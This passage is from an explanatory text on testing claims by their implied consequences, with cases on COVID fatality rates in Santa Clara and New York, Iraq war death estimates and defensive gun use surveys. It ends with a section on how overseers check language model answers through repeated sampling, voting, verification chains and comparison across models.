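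The ages of the people infected could matter more. Suppose older people in Santa Clara had stayed at home, so that their risk of catching the virus relative to younger people was half what it was in New York. People aged 65 and over accounted for 74% of New York's confirmed deaths, so the expected rate in New York would be about 1.5 times Santa Clara's.

**Death counts.** New York City probably counted too few covid-19 deaths. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 24,172 more people died there between 11 March and 2 May than in a normal year, and only 18,879 of them were confirmed or probable covid-19 deaths. The city might also have attributed some deaths to the virus that had other causes. Leaving out every probable death lowers the toll by 23%, since the NYC Health Department's *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Daily Data Summary* (2020) lists about 8,450 deaths up to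 17 April among people who had tested positive. Undercounting could help reconcile the low rate with New York's toll only if Santa Clara missed a larger share of its deaths than New York did, and then Santa Clara's true rate would be higher than 0.2%. If both places missed the same share, the error would cancel out of the comparison.

In a revised version of their paper, Bendavid and colleagues noted that a quarter of New York's deaths seemed to have occurred in nursing homes, where the virus is especially deadly. Removing all of these deaths from New York's count is generous to their estimate, since Santa Clara's count included any nursing-home deaths there.

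The table shows the share of New Yorkers who must have caught the virus if the Santa Clara rate was 0.2%, the top of the range.

| Change in favour of the low rate | Using deaths to 17 April | Using deaths to mid-May |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 121% |
| Adjust for New York's older population | 59% | 109% |
| Assume older people in Santa Clara were half as exposed | 45% | 83% |
| Leave out all probable deaths | 50% | 95% |
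| Leave out all nursing-home deaths | 49% | 91% |
| All four changes | 23% | 43% |

No single change brings the requirement near the survey's 22.7%. All four together do so on the April count but not on the later one, and the changes overlap, because many of the probable deaths were in nursing homes, where most residents are old. *Epidemiological characteristics of the B.1.526 SARS-CoV-2 variant* estimates from a model that only 16.6% of the city had caught the virus by the end of May, and *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* puts the share at about 20% by early June. At the bottom of the Santa Clara range, 0.12%, all four changes would still leave a requirement of 38%, even on the April count.

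Bendavid and colleagues also suggested that more infected people die where hospitals are overwhelmed, and gave New York as an example. For the 0.2% figure to hold with hospital strain as the only explanation, strain would have had to triple the fatality rate based on the April count, and raise it five- or sixfold based on the later one.

An effect that large would also imply that infected New Yorkers died far more often than infected people of the same age elsewhere. Rickards and Kilpatrick found that infected New Yorkers aged 65 and over died less often than those in England and Switzerland, though more often than those in Belgium. Their comparison uses confirmed deaths, and including probable ones would raise New York's rates by 22 to 36%, far less than a tripling. Infected New Yorkers under 65 did die more often than infected people their age in most of the other places, but they made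 up only about a quarter of the deaths. Even if strain doubled their fatality rate, the city's total deaths would have been only about 13% lower without it.

The infection fatality rate was also well above 0.2% in places with far smaller outbreaks. Levin and colleagues report a rate of about 0.5% for Salt Lake City, and a survey that found antibodies in only about 1% of people in Utah. In *COVID-19, infection fatality rate (IFR) implied by the serology, antibody, testing*, Wilson (2025) calculates a rate of 0.85% for New York itself, more than four times the top of the Santa Clara range.

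Ioannidis (2020), one of the Santa Clara researchers, later argued in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data* that fatality rates differ substantially between places, partly because of age and the mix of people infected. This is compatible with the New York figures, but it means that a rate from one county can't be used as a guide to the disease in general.

### When a bound beats a best guess

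The comparison with the antibody survey needs an estimate of how many people had caught the virus. A cruder check uses the city's whole population as the upper limit. If all 8.4 million New Yorkers had been infected by 17 April, 11,000 deaths would mean a fatality rate of 0.13%. The rate in the city could not have been lower unless many people had caught the virus twice within weeks. Talking Points Memo's *Have Fatality Numbers From New York Already Debunked the Santa Clara Serology* made this argument a few days later, when the toll was 13,683, and called the result a "hard lower bound". The bound was then 0.16%, or 0.11% counting only laboratory-confirmed deaths.

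A bound like this is better than a best guess when the claim falls on the wrong side of it. A best guess can be wrong, so a mismatch only makes the claim less likely, by an amount that depends on how the errors combine. The bound relies on infections not outnumbering residents, which is close to a logical consequence, and the 0.12% figure violates it regardless of what anyone believes about grocery shoppers or the accuracy of antibody tests. The delay from infection to death cannot weaken the bound either, because later deaths only raise it.

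A claim that satisfies the bound may still be false. In mid-April, a fatality rate of 0.2% was still possible, and rejecting it required judging that 65% of the city was too many people to have been infected. Talking Points Memo tried a tighter limit by assuming that at most a third of New Yorkers had caught the virus, which gives a minimum rate of 0.49%. But the one-third figure was a guess, so 0.49% was not a hard bound.

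By mid-May about 20,400 people had died, or 0.24% of the population. That ruled out the whole Santa Clara range without any survey, which was not possible with the guess. The same calculation gives a higher minimum for older people. Of the city's 552,000 residents aged 75 and over, 7,731 had died with a positive test, so the fatality rate at that age was at least 1.4%.

The bound still depends on the virus having caused the deaths, but even a sceptic who ignores every death certificate can use the number of deaths above normal. The 24,172 extra deaths up to 2 May were 0.29% of the population. A rate of 0.2% would require every New Yorker to have caught the virus and about 30% of those extra deaths to have had some other cause.

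## Deciding what a failed check refutes

When a predicted consequence fails to appear, the claim may be false, or, as Duhem pointed out, one of the auxiliary assumptions may be. The figure used for comparison may also be wrong, since somebody had to count or estimate it. Logic alone does not settle which one to reject, and people who want to keep a claim can usually find something else to blame.

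A good rule is to treat an explanation for a failed check as a new claim and test what it would imply, as Lumley did when Surgisphere blamed a misclassified Asian hospital. The explanation must be true and must also account for the whole discrepancy. Suppose a city says that a new bus lane has doubled the journeys on a route from 10,000 to 20,000 a day, yet fare income has not changed. The city explains that many passengers travel free. If 2,000 of the original journeys were free, free journeys must have risen sixfold, to 12,000, and the card readers on the buses should show it. If they show a rise to 3,000, the explanation is true but accounts for only a tenth of the extra journeys.

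A rescue that passes its test returns the claim to roughly the probability it had before the failed check. A rescue that nobody can test may still be correct, but the less probable it was to begin with, the more it lowers the probability of the claim.

### Deaths in Iraq

In October 2006 the *Lancet* published an estimate that the war in Iraq had caused about 655,000 deaths. *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006) based this estimate on interviews by Iraqi doctors in 1,849 households across 47 neighbourhoods. The death rate in these households had risen from 5.5 per 1,000 people a year before the invasion of March 2003 to 13.3 after it. Violence accounted for about 601,000 of the extra deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 426,000 to 794,000. The households had reported 302 violent deaths, so each represented about 2,000 nationwide.

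Iraq Body Count, a British project that compiles press reports of violent civilian deaths, had recorded fewer than 50,000. Four days after the estimate appeared, the project's press release *Reality checks* (Dardagan, Sloboda and Dougherty, 2006) set out what else would have to be true if the estimate were correct. The table gives the release's main figures and its count of car bombs.

| Implied consequence | Implied figure | Recorded figure | Who recorded it |
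|---|---|---|---|
| Violent deaths a day, first half of 2006 | 1,000 | 80 | Health Ministry and Baghdad morgue |
| People injured, mid-2004 to mid-2006 | 800,000 | 59,372 treated | Health Ministry |
| Death certificates for violent deaths | 550,000 | 50,000 deaths | Health Ministry and Baghdad morgue |
| Share of adult men killed | Over 7% | None | Nobody |
| Car bombs a day, June 2005 to June 2006 | 20 | 2–3 | Pentagon |

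The injury figure needed the most assumptions. In this war, as in others, about three people were wounded for each one killed, which would have meant 1.8 million wounded. Iraq Body Count more cautiously assumed three wounded for each death from a bomb or air strike, one for every two deaths from gunfire, and none for other deaths. Even so, hospitals had treated only about 7% of the number of wounded this implied.

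Burnham and colleagues replied that official records and press reports miss most deaths in a war. They could find no conflict except Bosnia in which such sources had captured more than 20% of the deaths that surveys found. In Guatemala, newspapers had reported over half of political killings in the quieter years but less than 5% in the most violent ones. A companion report, *The Human Cost of the War in Iraq* (Burnham, Doocy and colleagues, 2006), added that Iraq's records had been poor even before the war. With 24 million people and a death rate of 5 per 1,000, Iraq should have had 120,000 deaths in 2002, but the government had supposedly documented fewer than 40,000.

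This reply implies that if the ministry still captured one violent death in three, it should have known of about 200,000, four times as many as it did. For its records to fit the survey, it must have captured only about 8%. Iraq Body Count, which had obtained the ministry's total of 84,025 deaths for 2002, said the reply's figure for that year was also wrong. The ministry's total left out the Kurdish regions, home to at least 12% of the population. By the survey team's estimates, the ministry had therefore registered about 80% of deaths in the area it covered.

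The survey created another difficulty for the reply. Interviewers asked to see a death certificate for 545 of the 629 deaths that households reported, and saw one for 501, or 92%. Even if none of the 84 deaths they didn't ask about had a certificate, the share would be 80%. Somebody must therefore have issued around half a million certificates for violent deaths. The companion report argued that national statistics could still be poor, because families needed a certificate for burial, while the chaos of the war had disrupted the compiling of national totals. It also mentioned a suspicion that officials were manipulating the records.

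Iraq Body Count's *How plausible is 600,000 violent Iraq deaths?* (2007) then tests the explanation that officials had lost or hidden the national figures. If they had, the hospitals that issued the certificates would still know about the deaths. Any hospital could have shown that it had recorded far more violent deaths than the national figures allowed, but none had come forward. The companion report gives a reason to discount this argument from silence somewhat. Of the 34,000 doctors in Iraq in 2003, an estimated 12,000 had left and 2,000 had been murdered, so hospital staff may have had little time or wish to challenge the government.

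Burnham and his co-author Les Roberts proposed a different test in Slate. If their estimate was right, about three times as many Iraqis were dying each week as in 2002, whereas the lower counts implied an increase of only about 10%. They said that visiting graveyards or checking the records of a few morgues would quickly show which estimate was closer to the truth. The journalist Fred Kaplan answered that nobody could safely make such visits, and that Burnham and Roberts had themselves said that morgues receive only a small share of the dead.

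The ministry's totals allow a rough version of this test. Registered deaths from all causes rose by 38%, from 84,025 in 2002 to 115,785 in 2005. The survey's rates imply that deaths in 2005 were nearly three times the pre-war level. The two increases would agree if registration had become about half as complete, which is quite possible in a war. The all-cause totals are therefore weaker evidence against the survey than the ministry's count of violent deaths, which is consistent with the survey only if the ministry missed more than nine in ten.

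### Checks that share an assumption

The first three comparisons in the table all rely on the Health Ministry, so they are not separate refutations. Hospitals telephoned the ministry to report both the dead and the wounded. If that system had broken down, all three mismatches would have appeared, whatever the true number of deaths.

Suppose a reader gives the survey a 50% chance of being right. The reader thinks that if it is right, each of the three mismatches has a 20% chance of arising from bad records, and that if it is wrong, all three are certain. If the mismatches are independent, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, and the probability that the survey is right falls to under 1%. If one breakdown in the records would produce all three, the ratio is 0.2 and the probability falls only to 17%.

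The injuries add a little more than this suggests, because wounded people have a strong reason to go to a hospital, and Iraq Body Count expected hospitals to know more about the wounded than about the dead. But saying that hospitals treated the wounded and never recorded them is the same excuse as before. The share of men killed is not a separate check either, because it restates the estimate as a percentage, and the only evidence against it is that nobody had noticed such a loss.

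The car bombs are a better test because the comparison uses press reports and American military counts. According to Iraq Body Count, the survey implied 150 car-bomb deaths a day between June 2005 and June 2006. A deadly car bomb killed seven or eight people on average, so that figure would require about 20 deadly car bombs a day. The Pentagon counted two or three a day, including those that killed nobody. Reporters concentrated in Baghdad might have missed some bombs elsewhere, but half of the car bombs in the press reports were outside the capital.

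The comparison also has weaknesses. The implied 150 deaths a day are extrapolated from only 30 deaths in the sample, where the Pentagon's count would predict about four. Interviewers visited 40 neighbouring households at a time, so one large bomb could have killed several people in the sample. The companion report also says that families may have mistaken some mortar shells for car bombs. These problems might explain part of the sevenfold excess, but their effect would have to be very large to explain all of it.

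### What other surveys found

Household surveys don't use the ministry's records, so they can help to decide whether the records or the estimate was wrong. The table uses figures from the surveys and from *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* (Spagat, 2024), which compares every source that covers the war from its start.

| Survey | Households | Deaths up to | Violent deaths | 95% interval |
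|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Living Conditions Survey | 21,668 | May 2004 | 24,000 | 18,000–29,000 |
| *Lancet* survey | 1,849 | Mid-2006 | 601,000 | 426,000–794,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | 9,345 | Mid-2006 | 151,000 | 104,000–223,000 |
| 2011 survey, deaths in the household | 1,976 | Mid-2011 | 200,000 | 140,000–270,000 |
| 2011 survey, deaths of siblings | 1,976 | Mid-2011 | 140,000 | 110,000–180,000 |

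The Living Conditions Survey was already available in 2006. The *Lancet* survey recorded 45 violent deaths for almost the same period as that survey covered, which scales up to about 90,000 deaths, nearly four times the Living Conditions Survey's figure.

The Iraq Family Health Survey gives the most direct comparison because it covers the same months. Alkhuzai, Ahmad and colleagues (2008), in *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006*, calculated that their interviewers would have had to miss up to 87% of violent deaths if the *Lancet* survey's figure of 925 a day in its final year was right. They thought this highly improbable in a larger and better-controlled survey. But the Family Health Survey was not fully independent of the other sources. Security problems kept interviewers out of 115 neighbourhoods, and the researchers used Iraq Body Count's data to help fill the gaps in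 Baghdad and Anbar. Government ministries ran the survey, so anyone who suspected an official cover-up could discount it too.

*Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, 2013) reports the 2011 survey, which Burnham helped carry out. *The 2003 Iraq War and Avoidable Death Toll* (Rawaf, 2013) gives the survey's estimate as about half a million excess deaths, with substantial uncertainty. That estimate covers five more years than the 2006 estimate of 655,000, including some of the most violent, and it includes deaths from causes other than violence, so the two are further apart than they look. The violent deaths in the table are Spagat's own estimates from the 2011 survey's data, and they come to between a quarter and a third of the *Lancet* survey's figure for the period up to mid-2006.

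The estimate therefore seems to have been much too high. The records were also incomplete, but by far less than the estimate implied. Alkhuzai and colleagues' figure is about three times Iraq Body Count's total at the time. Spagat considers even their figure too high, because two adjustments for missed deaths had roughly doubled it. He finds that Iraq Body Count's current figures, with combatants added, lie in the middle of the reliable sources. Spagat is not neutral, as he has published with the project's founders and had criticised the *Lancet* survey's sampling years earlier. However, the surveys disagree regardless of his judgement. Even a method that gives the *Lancet* survey an unusually wide interval puts the lower end at about 293,000, well above the Family Health Survey's upper limit.

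### What rejecting the estimate implies

A critic's explanation of what went wrong also has consequences that should be checked. Kaplan argued in Slate that the survey's pre-war death rate of 5.5 per 1,000 was too low and that the United Nations put it at 10. That figure would cut the excess from 7.8 to 3.3 per 1,000, and the total from 655,000 to about 277,000. But the survey counted violent deaths directly, so its estimate of 601,000 violent deaths would not change. The survey also found 6 non-violent deaths per 1,000 a year after the invasion. If the true pre-war rate was 10, non-violent deaths must have fallen by about 40% during a war. It is easier to believe that families forgot some non-violent deaths in both periods, which would not affect the estimate of violent deaths.

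Another criticism was that the interviewers had started near main streets, where bombs and gunfights are more common. If that explains the whole difference between 601,000 and 151,000, the sampled households must have lost about four times as many people to violence as the average household. Burnham and Roberts answered that each group of 40 houses stretched over two or three blocks, and that most victims probably died away from home. Kaplan replied that unemployment, fuel shortages and sectarian divisions kept many Iraqis close to home. He may be right, but a fourfold difference is a lot to attribute to the choice of street.

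Spagat raises doubts about the data themselves. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research formally censured Burnham for refusing to disclose essential facts about the survey's methods. Spagat also cites evidence of fabrication, which Burnham's university did not investigate. One neighbourhood's data include 24 violent deaths in July 2006, after the period the estimate was supposed to cover. Those deaths add about 50,000 to the national total, which is much too small an error to explain the gap. The failed checks were good evidence that something was wrong with the estimate, but they could not show what.

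### Defensive gun use in the United States

In the 1990s the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz estimated from a telephone survey of 4,977 people that Americans used guns to defend themselves about 2.5 million times a year. David Hemenway, a public health researcher, compared this with the National Crime Victimization Survey, a federal household survey. There were fewer than six million burglaries in 1992 by that survey's estimate, and in most burglaries nobody is at home. Hemenway calculated that for Kleck and Gertz's figures to be right, residents must have used guns against burglars in more than 100% of burglaries of occupied homes.

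If the crime survey's count were complete, this would be a hard bound, like the population of New York in the Santa Clara dispute. Kleck and Gertz (1997) argued in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation* that the count is incomplete, because the survey misses many burglaries and because people who defend themselves with a gun often possess it illegally and so keep quiet about the incident. They also pointed out that only about 40 of the 194 incidents in their own survey involved burglary, too few for a reliable estimate.

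Each of these replies can be tested. A count of 40 has a margin of error of about 30% from chance alone, so the small sample could explain a modest excess over the number of burglaries but not a large one. Illegal possession is a better explanation for guns carried in the street than for guns kept at home, since most American adults may legally keep one there. Anyone who offers that explanation must also say why people would hide an incident from a government survey but describe it to a stranger on the telephone.

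Kleck and Gertz added that an implausible figure for one type of crime is not evidence against the total, just as a poll can predict an election while being wrong about a small group of voters. That is true if the error comes from chance, but if people reported incidents that did not happen, or did not happen that year, the same error probably affects the figures for other crimes.

Hemenway made a similar comparison with gunshot wounds. The survey's figures implied that defenders believed they had wounded or killed someone 207,000 times a year, which seemed too many given how many patients emergency rooms treated for them. Kleck and Gertz replied that they had warned against using these answers, and that wounded criminals avoid hospitals because staff must report gunshot wounds to the police. They estimated that less than a tenth of assault wounds are life-threatening. By that estimate, up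 to about 20,000 people a year would still have had wounds too serious to hide, and most of them should have ended up in hospitals or morgues.

### False positives for rare events

Hemenway's broader objection was that surveys greatly overestimate rare events if even a few people wrongly say yes. The United States had roughly 190 million adults at the time, so 2.5 million defenders would be 1.3% of them. If *p* is the true share, *m* the share of real defenders who deny it, and *f* the share of everyone else who wrongly claim it, then:

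share who say yes = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

The table shows what the true number would be if the survey found 2.5 million, assuming one incident per person.

| Real defenders who deny it | Others who wrongly claim it | True number |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.5 million |
| 50% | 0% | 5 million |
| 50% | 0.5% | 3.1 million |
| 50% | 1% | 1.2 million |
| 50% | 1.3% | About 60,000 |

Kleck and Gertz accepted that some answers were false, but said the balance between the two kinds of error was what mattered. They thought false denials were far more likely, because a person could hide a real incident with a single "no", whereas someone inventing one had to give up to 19 consistent answers to rapid questions. This is reasonable for each person, but people without an incident to report outnumbered those with one by about 75 to 1. The errors therefore cancel out only if real defenders are about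 75 times as likely as everyone else to give a false answer. In the fourth row of the table, they are 50 times as likely, and the survey's estimate is still double the true number.

The detailed questions also do little to catch honest mistakes about dates. Someone who frightened off a burglar eighteen months ago but remembers it as last winter can answer them all consistently. The Iraq survey was better protected against this kind of error because a death certificate could confirm that a death had happened.

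Kleck and Gertz noted that at least fifteen other surveys had produced estimates of 700,000 or more. These surveys rule out a fluke in one sample, but they also asked about a rare event, so the same small rate of false answers could have inflated all their estimates. The crime survey's estimate of about 80,000 a year has the opposite problem, because the survey never asks directly about using a gun in self-defence and records it only if victims mention it when describing their response to a crime. According to Kleck and Gertz, even Philip Cook, a researcher who had long relied on the crime survey's estimate, now held that no existing survey could give a meaningful figure. Hemenway's comparisons give good reason to doubt the 2.5 million estimate, but they don't show that the 80,000 estimate is correct.

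### Consequences that may arrive late

A check can fail even when the claim, the assumptions and the figures are all sound, because the consequence is not due yet. For example, a government might say that a new grant has doubled the number of people starting a three-year nursing course, from 10,000 to 20,000 a year. If the number of newly qualified nurses has not changed two years later, that result is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the check has no value.

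A delay can excuse a missing consequence only if the consequences that should come sooner have appeared. First-year classes should already be twice as large, and colleges should have needed more teachers and hospital placements. If enrolment is still 10,000, waiting another year will not help the claim. If the delay is the right explanation, the number of newly qualified nurses should rise in the third year unless many more students drop out.

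Delays often vary, and when they do, part of the effect should appear early. If a third of the students were on a faster, two-year course, the number of new nurses should already have risen by about a third. Anyone who defends a claim by saying it is too soon to tell should therefore state, before the next figures come out, how much of the effect to expect by what date.

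## Comparing a model's answer with its other answers

An overseer who cannot look up a model's answer can ask the model again. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model that is guessing will often give a different answer the second time. If the model gives the same answer every time, that is some evidence that the answer is correct, but the evidence is weaker the more often the model repeats its mistakes.

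Suppose a model gives the same answer ten times in a row on 90% of the questions it gets right and on 30% of those it gets wrong. Ten identical answers then have a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability that the answer is right from 50% to 75%. If the model instead repeats its answer on 80% of the questions it gets wrong, the ratio is only 1.125 and the probability rises to 53%.

### Taking a vote

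Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model answer each question 40 times, writing out its reasoning before each answer, and took the most common final answer. This method, which they called self-consistency, relies on the idea that correct reasoning leads to the same answer, whereas mistakes lead to various wrong ones.

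In one typical question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. The table shows two invented votes, each with ten samples, of which only four are correct.

| Answer | Mistake | Votes if the errors differ | Votes if the errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | None | 4 | 4 |
| $26 | Forgot the baking | 3 | 6 |
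| $24 | Forgot breakfast | 2 | 0 |
| $32 | Forgot both | 1 | 0 |

The first vote gives the right answer even though most of the samples are wrong. In the second, the model is right just as often, but the wrong answer, $26, wins, and drawing more samples would only make it more likely to win.

In 2022, a model's errors usually differed from one sample to the next. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, voting raised the score of Google's PaLM model to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a single answer built from the most likely word at each step. The best models now gain much less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 97.4% on a 77-question paper of the American law school admission test with or without a vote of five, and that the leading models' few errors were the same in all five samples. On a set of 1,037 questions, small models still gained four to five percentage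 points, though for one of them voting made 58 correct answers wrong while correcting 98 others.

### Checking a longer text

Voting only works when answers are short enough to match, so it cannot be used on a biography. Manakul and colleagues proposed an alternative in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) and tested it on 238 passages that the language model GPT-3 had written about people. They generated 20 more versions of each passage and had a model judge whether each version supported each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is the share of versions that do not support it. If the original gives someone's birthplace as Leeds and 14 of the 20 versions name other towns, the sentence scores 0.7 and is probably wrong.

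The passages' average scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of their accuracy. The method needs no reference works, but it can penalise a true detail that the model rarely mentions, such as a birthplace, because versions that leave out the detail do not support it.

### Verification chains

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had the model ask itself more specific questions. Their procedure, a verification chain, has four steps:

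1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft to fit its answers.

In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. In response to a verification question about her birthplace, the model answered Chicago, and it left her out of the revised list.

The versions of the procedure differ in what the model's prompt contains during the third step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in the prompt. Language models continue the text they are given, so a draft that wrongly gives Clinton's birthplace as New York makes the answer more likely to repeat the error. The two-step version avoids this by putting the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt,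 so one wrong answer cannot influence the next.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested all this on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. The baseline was the first draft the same model wrote after being shown a few example questions and answers.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name people by profession and birthplace (56 questions) | Listed names that are right | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
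| List members of a Wikipedia category (55 questions) | Listed items that are right | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Questions with several short answers (418 questions) | F1 score | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 |
| Write a biography | Facts that an automatic checker supports | 56% | 61% | – | 64% |

The F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the model gave. Hiding the draft improved the results on every task, though only slightly on the third. Another version of the factored method added a prompt to compare each fact in the draft with the new answer, which raised the score for biographies to 71%.

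The method works because the model answered about 70% of the separate verification questions correctly, while only about 17% of the names in its lists of people were right. Open questions such as "Where was she born?" also worked better than yes/no questions on the category task, where the factored version reached 22% with the former and 19% with the latter. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained.

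Some of the improvement came from the model saying less. In the lists of people, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the drop in right names relatively small, though it is more than a third. The trade-off was better in the biographies, where the best version removed an average of nearly four wrong facts and about half a right one per biography, by the checker's scores.

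More recent work builds the procedure into training. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model to answer a question, write and answer a verification question, answer the original question again, and judge whether the answers are consistent.

### Changing the context or the assumption

Repeating an identical prompt may not reveal how fragile an answer is. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before the question. One arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace began with a remark that many tourists had visited an ancient castle that weekend. The researchers drew 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, measured how much the two sets differed, and treated a smaller difference as a sign of a more credible answer.

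The table gives average results for 16 models. Each figure is an AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Scoring at random would give 0.5.

| Task | Model states its confidence | Reworded question | Same question repeated | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Biographies | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
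| Programming | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Short factual questions | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Common sense | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The models' stated confidence was almost useless. On every task, adding a sentence worked better than repeating the question, but usually not by much, and in statistics neither method was far above guessing. The measure also has a flaw in principle, because it compares two sets of answers with each other, so a model that guesses in the same random way in both conditions should score well.

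Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, changed the assumption instead, prompting a model to explain a claim first as if it were true and then as if it were false. Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the right answer writes both times that the capital is Canberra, while an uncertain model is more likely to hedge. A separate program estimates the probability that the explanations contradict each other, and the consistency score is one minus the average of these probabilities. The test requires the model to disregard its instructions, because a model that has learned the right answer but argues for Sydney when prompted to could receive a low score.

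The researchers combined this score with the model's certainty, which they took from the difference between the probabilities it gave to the verdicts "true" and "false". The two scores determine what the fact-checking system does next:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict certain** | Answer without searching | Search for the disputed point |
| **Verdict uncertain** | Work out what information is missing, then search for it | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence each time |

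On a set of scientific claims, the average gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence and its accuracy was 24 percentage points when the model stated its own confidence, and 13 with the combined score. The full system was also better at fact-checking in most comparisons. With GPT-4o, its F1 score for false claims that require several facts to check was 0.76, against 0.68 for the best rival system. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its score for the same kind of claim was 0.70, slightly below the 0.73 of the one rival tested.

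The top-left cell of the table is the dangerous one. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood will give its verdict with high confidence and may produce arguments for it under either assumption, so the system will not search when a search is most needed.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Among nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Simply asking the model again therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

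They then tested ways of detecting the errors. One method measures how widely the meanings of the samples vary. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. The low score follows almost by definition, because an error that never varies leaves no variation to measure. A more informative result is that methods that don't rely on agreement also did worse on self-consistent errors. AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.63 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a classifier that uses the model's internal activity.

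Stronger models can be highly consistent without being any more accurate. Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) analysed 265,000 answers collected by graduate students, with 50 per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. It was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% overall, so strong agreement had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step, was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when it was that consistent, a ratio of about 1.9. Some of the agreement arose because the models favoured options in certain positions.

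Many newer models reason at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this reasoning by using two Qwen3 models in which it can be switched on or off without changing anything else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also prevented many errors, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. On those mathematics problems, voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to a perfect score, with reasoning on or off.

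Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident. None of 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a simple majority vote.

When a model's most common answer is wrong, voting makes a right answer less likely, as it did with the eggs. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that this happened on 57% of the GPQA Diamond problems for one small model and 66% for another. Voting also does little for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, because one early wrong action can commit them to the wrong result. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that voting improved agents' accuracy by at most two percentage points. Setting aside the tasks on which an agent's runs disagreed was more useful, but this missed the 5.5 to 10% of tasks on which the agents were consistently wrong.

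### Whether a second model helps

A second model may not have learned the same error. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model repeated a mistake. Giving their classifier the internal activity of a second model as well raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 on the self-consistent science errors of the Llama model they had tested earlier.

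In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second data set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

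The 9.6% and 60% figures are compatible because Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, while Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. An overseer cares about how often an answer is wrong when two models agree on it. That depends on how often both models fail on the same question and how often they then choose the same wrong option.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they give the same wrong answer to 1.3% of the questions, and only 2% of their shared answers are wrong. Suppose instead that the second model also misses 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They then give the same wrong answer to 7.2% of the questions, and 9% of their shared answers are wrong. The second model is still useful, since it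 contradicts 64% of the first one's mistakes, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than if their mistakes were unrelated.

Shared errors also distort grading. If a grader model makes the same error as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grader.

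Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that panels of models can choose between answers better than models trained to grade each step of a solution, but in its analysis this result depends on how independent the panel members' errors are.

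### Restating a claim and looking it up

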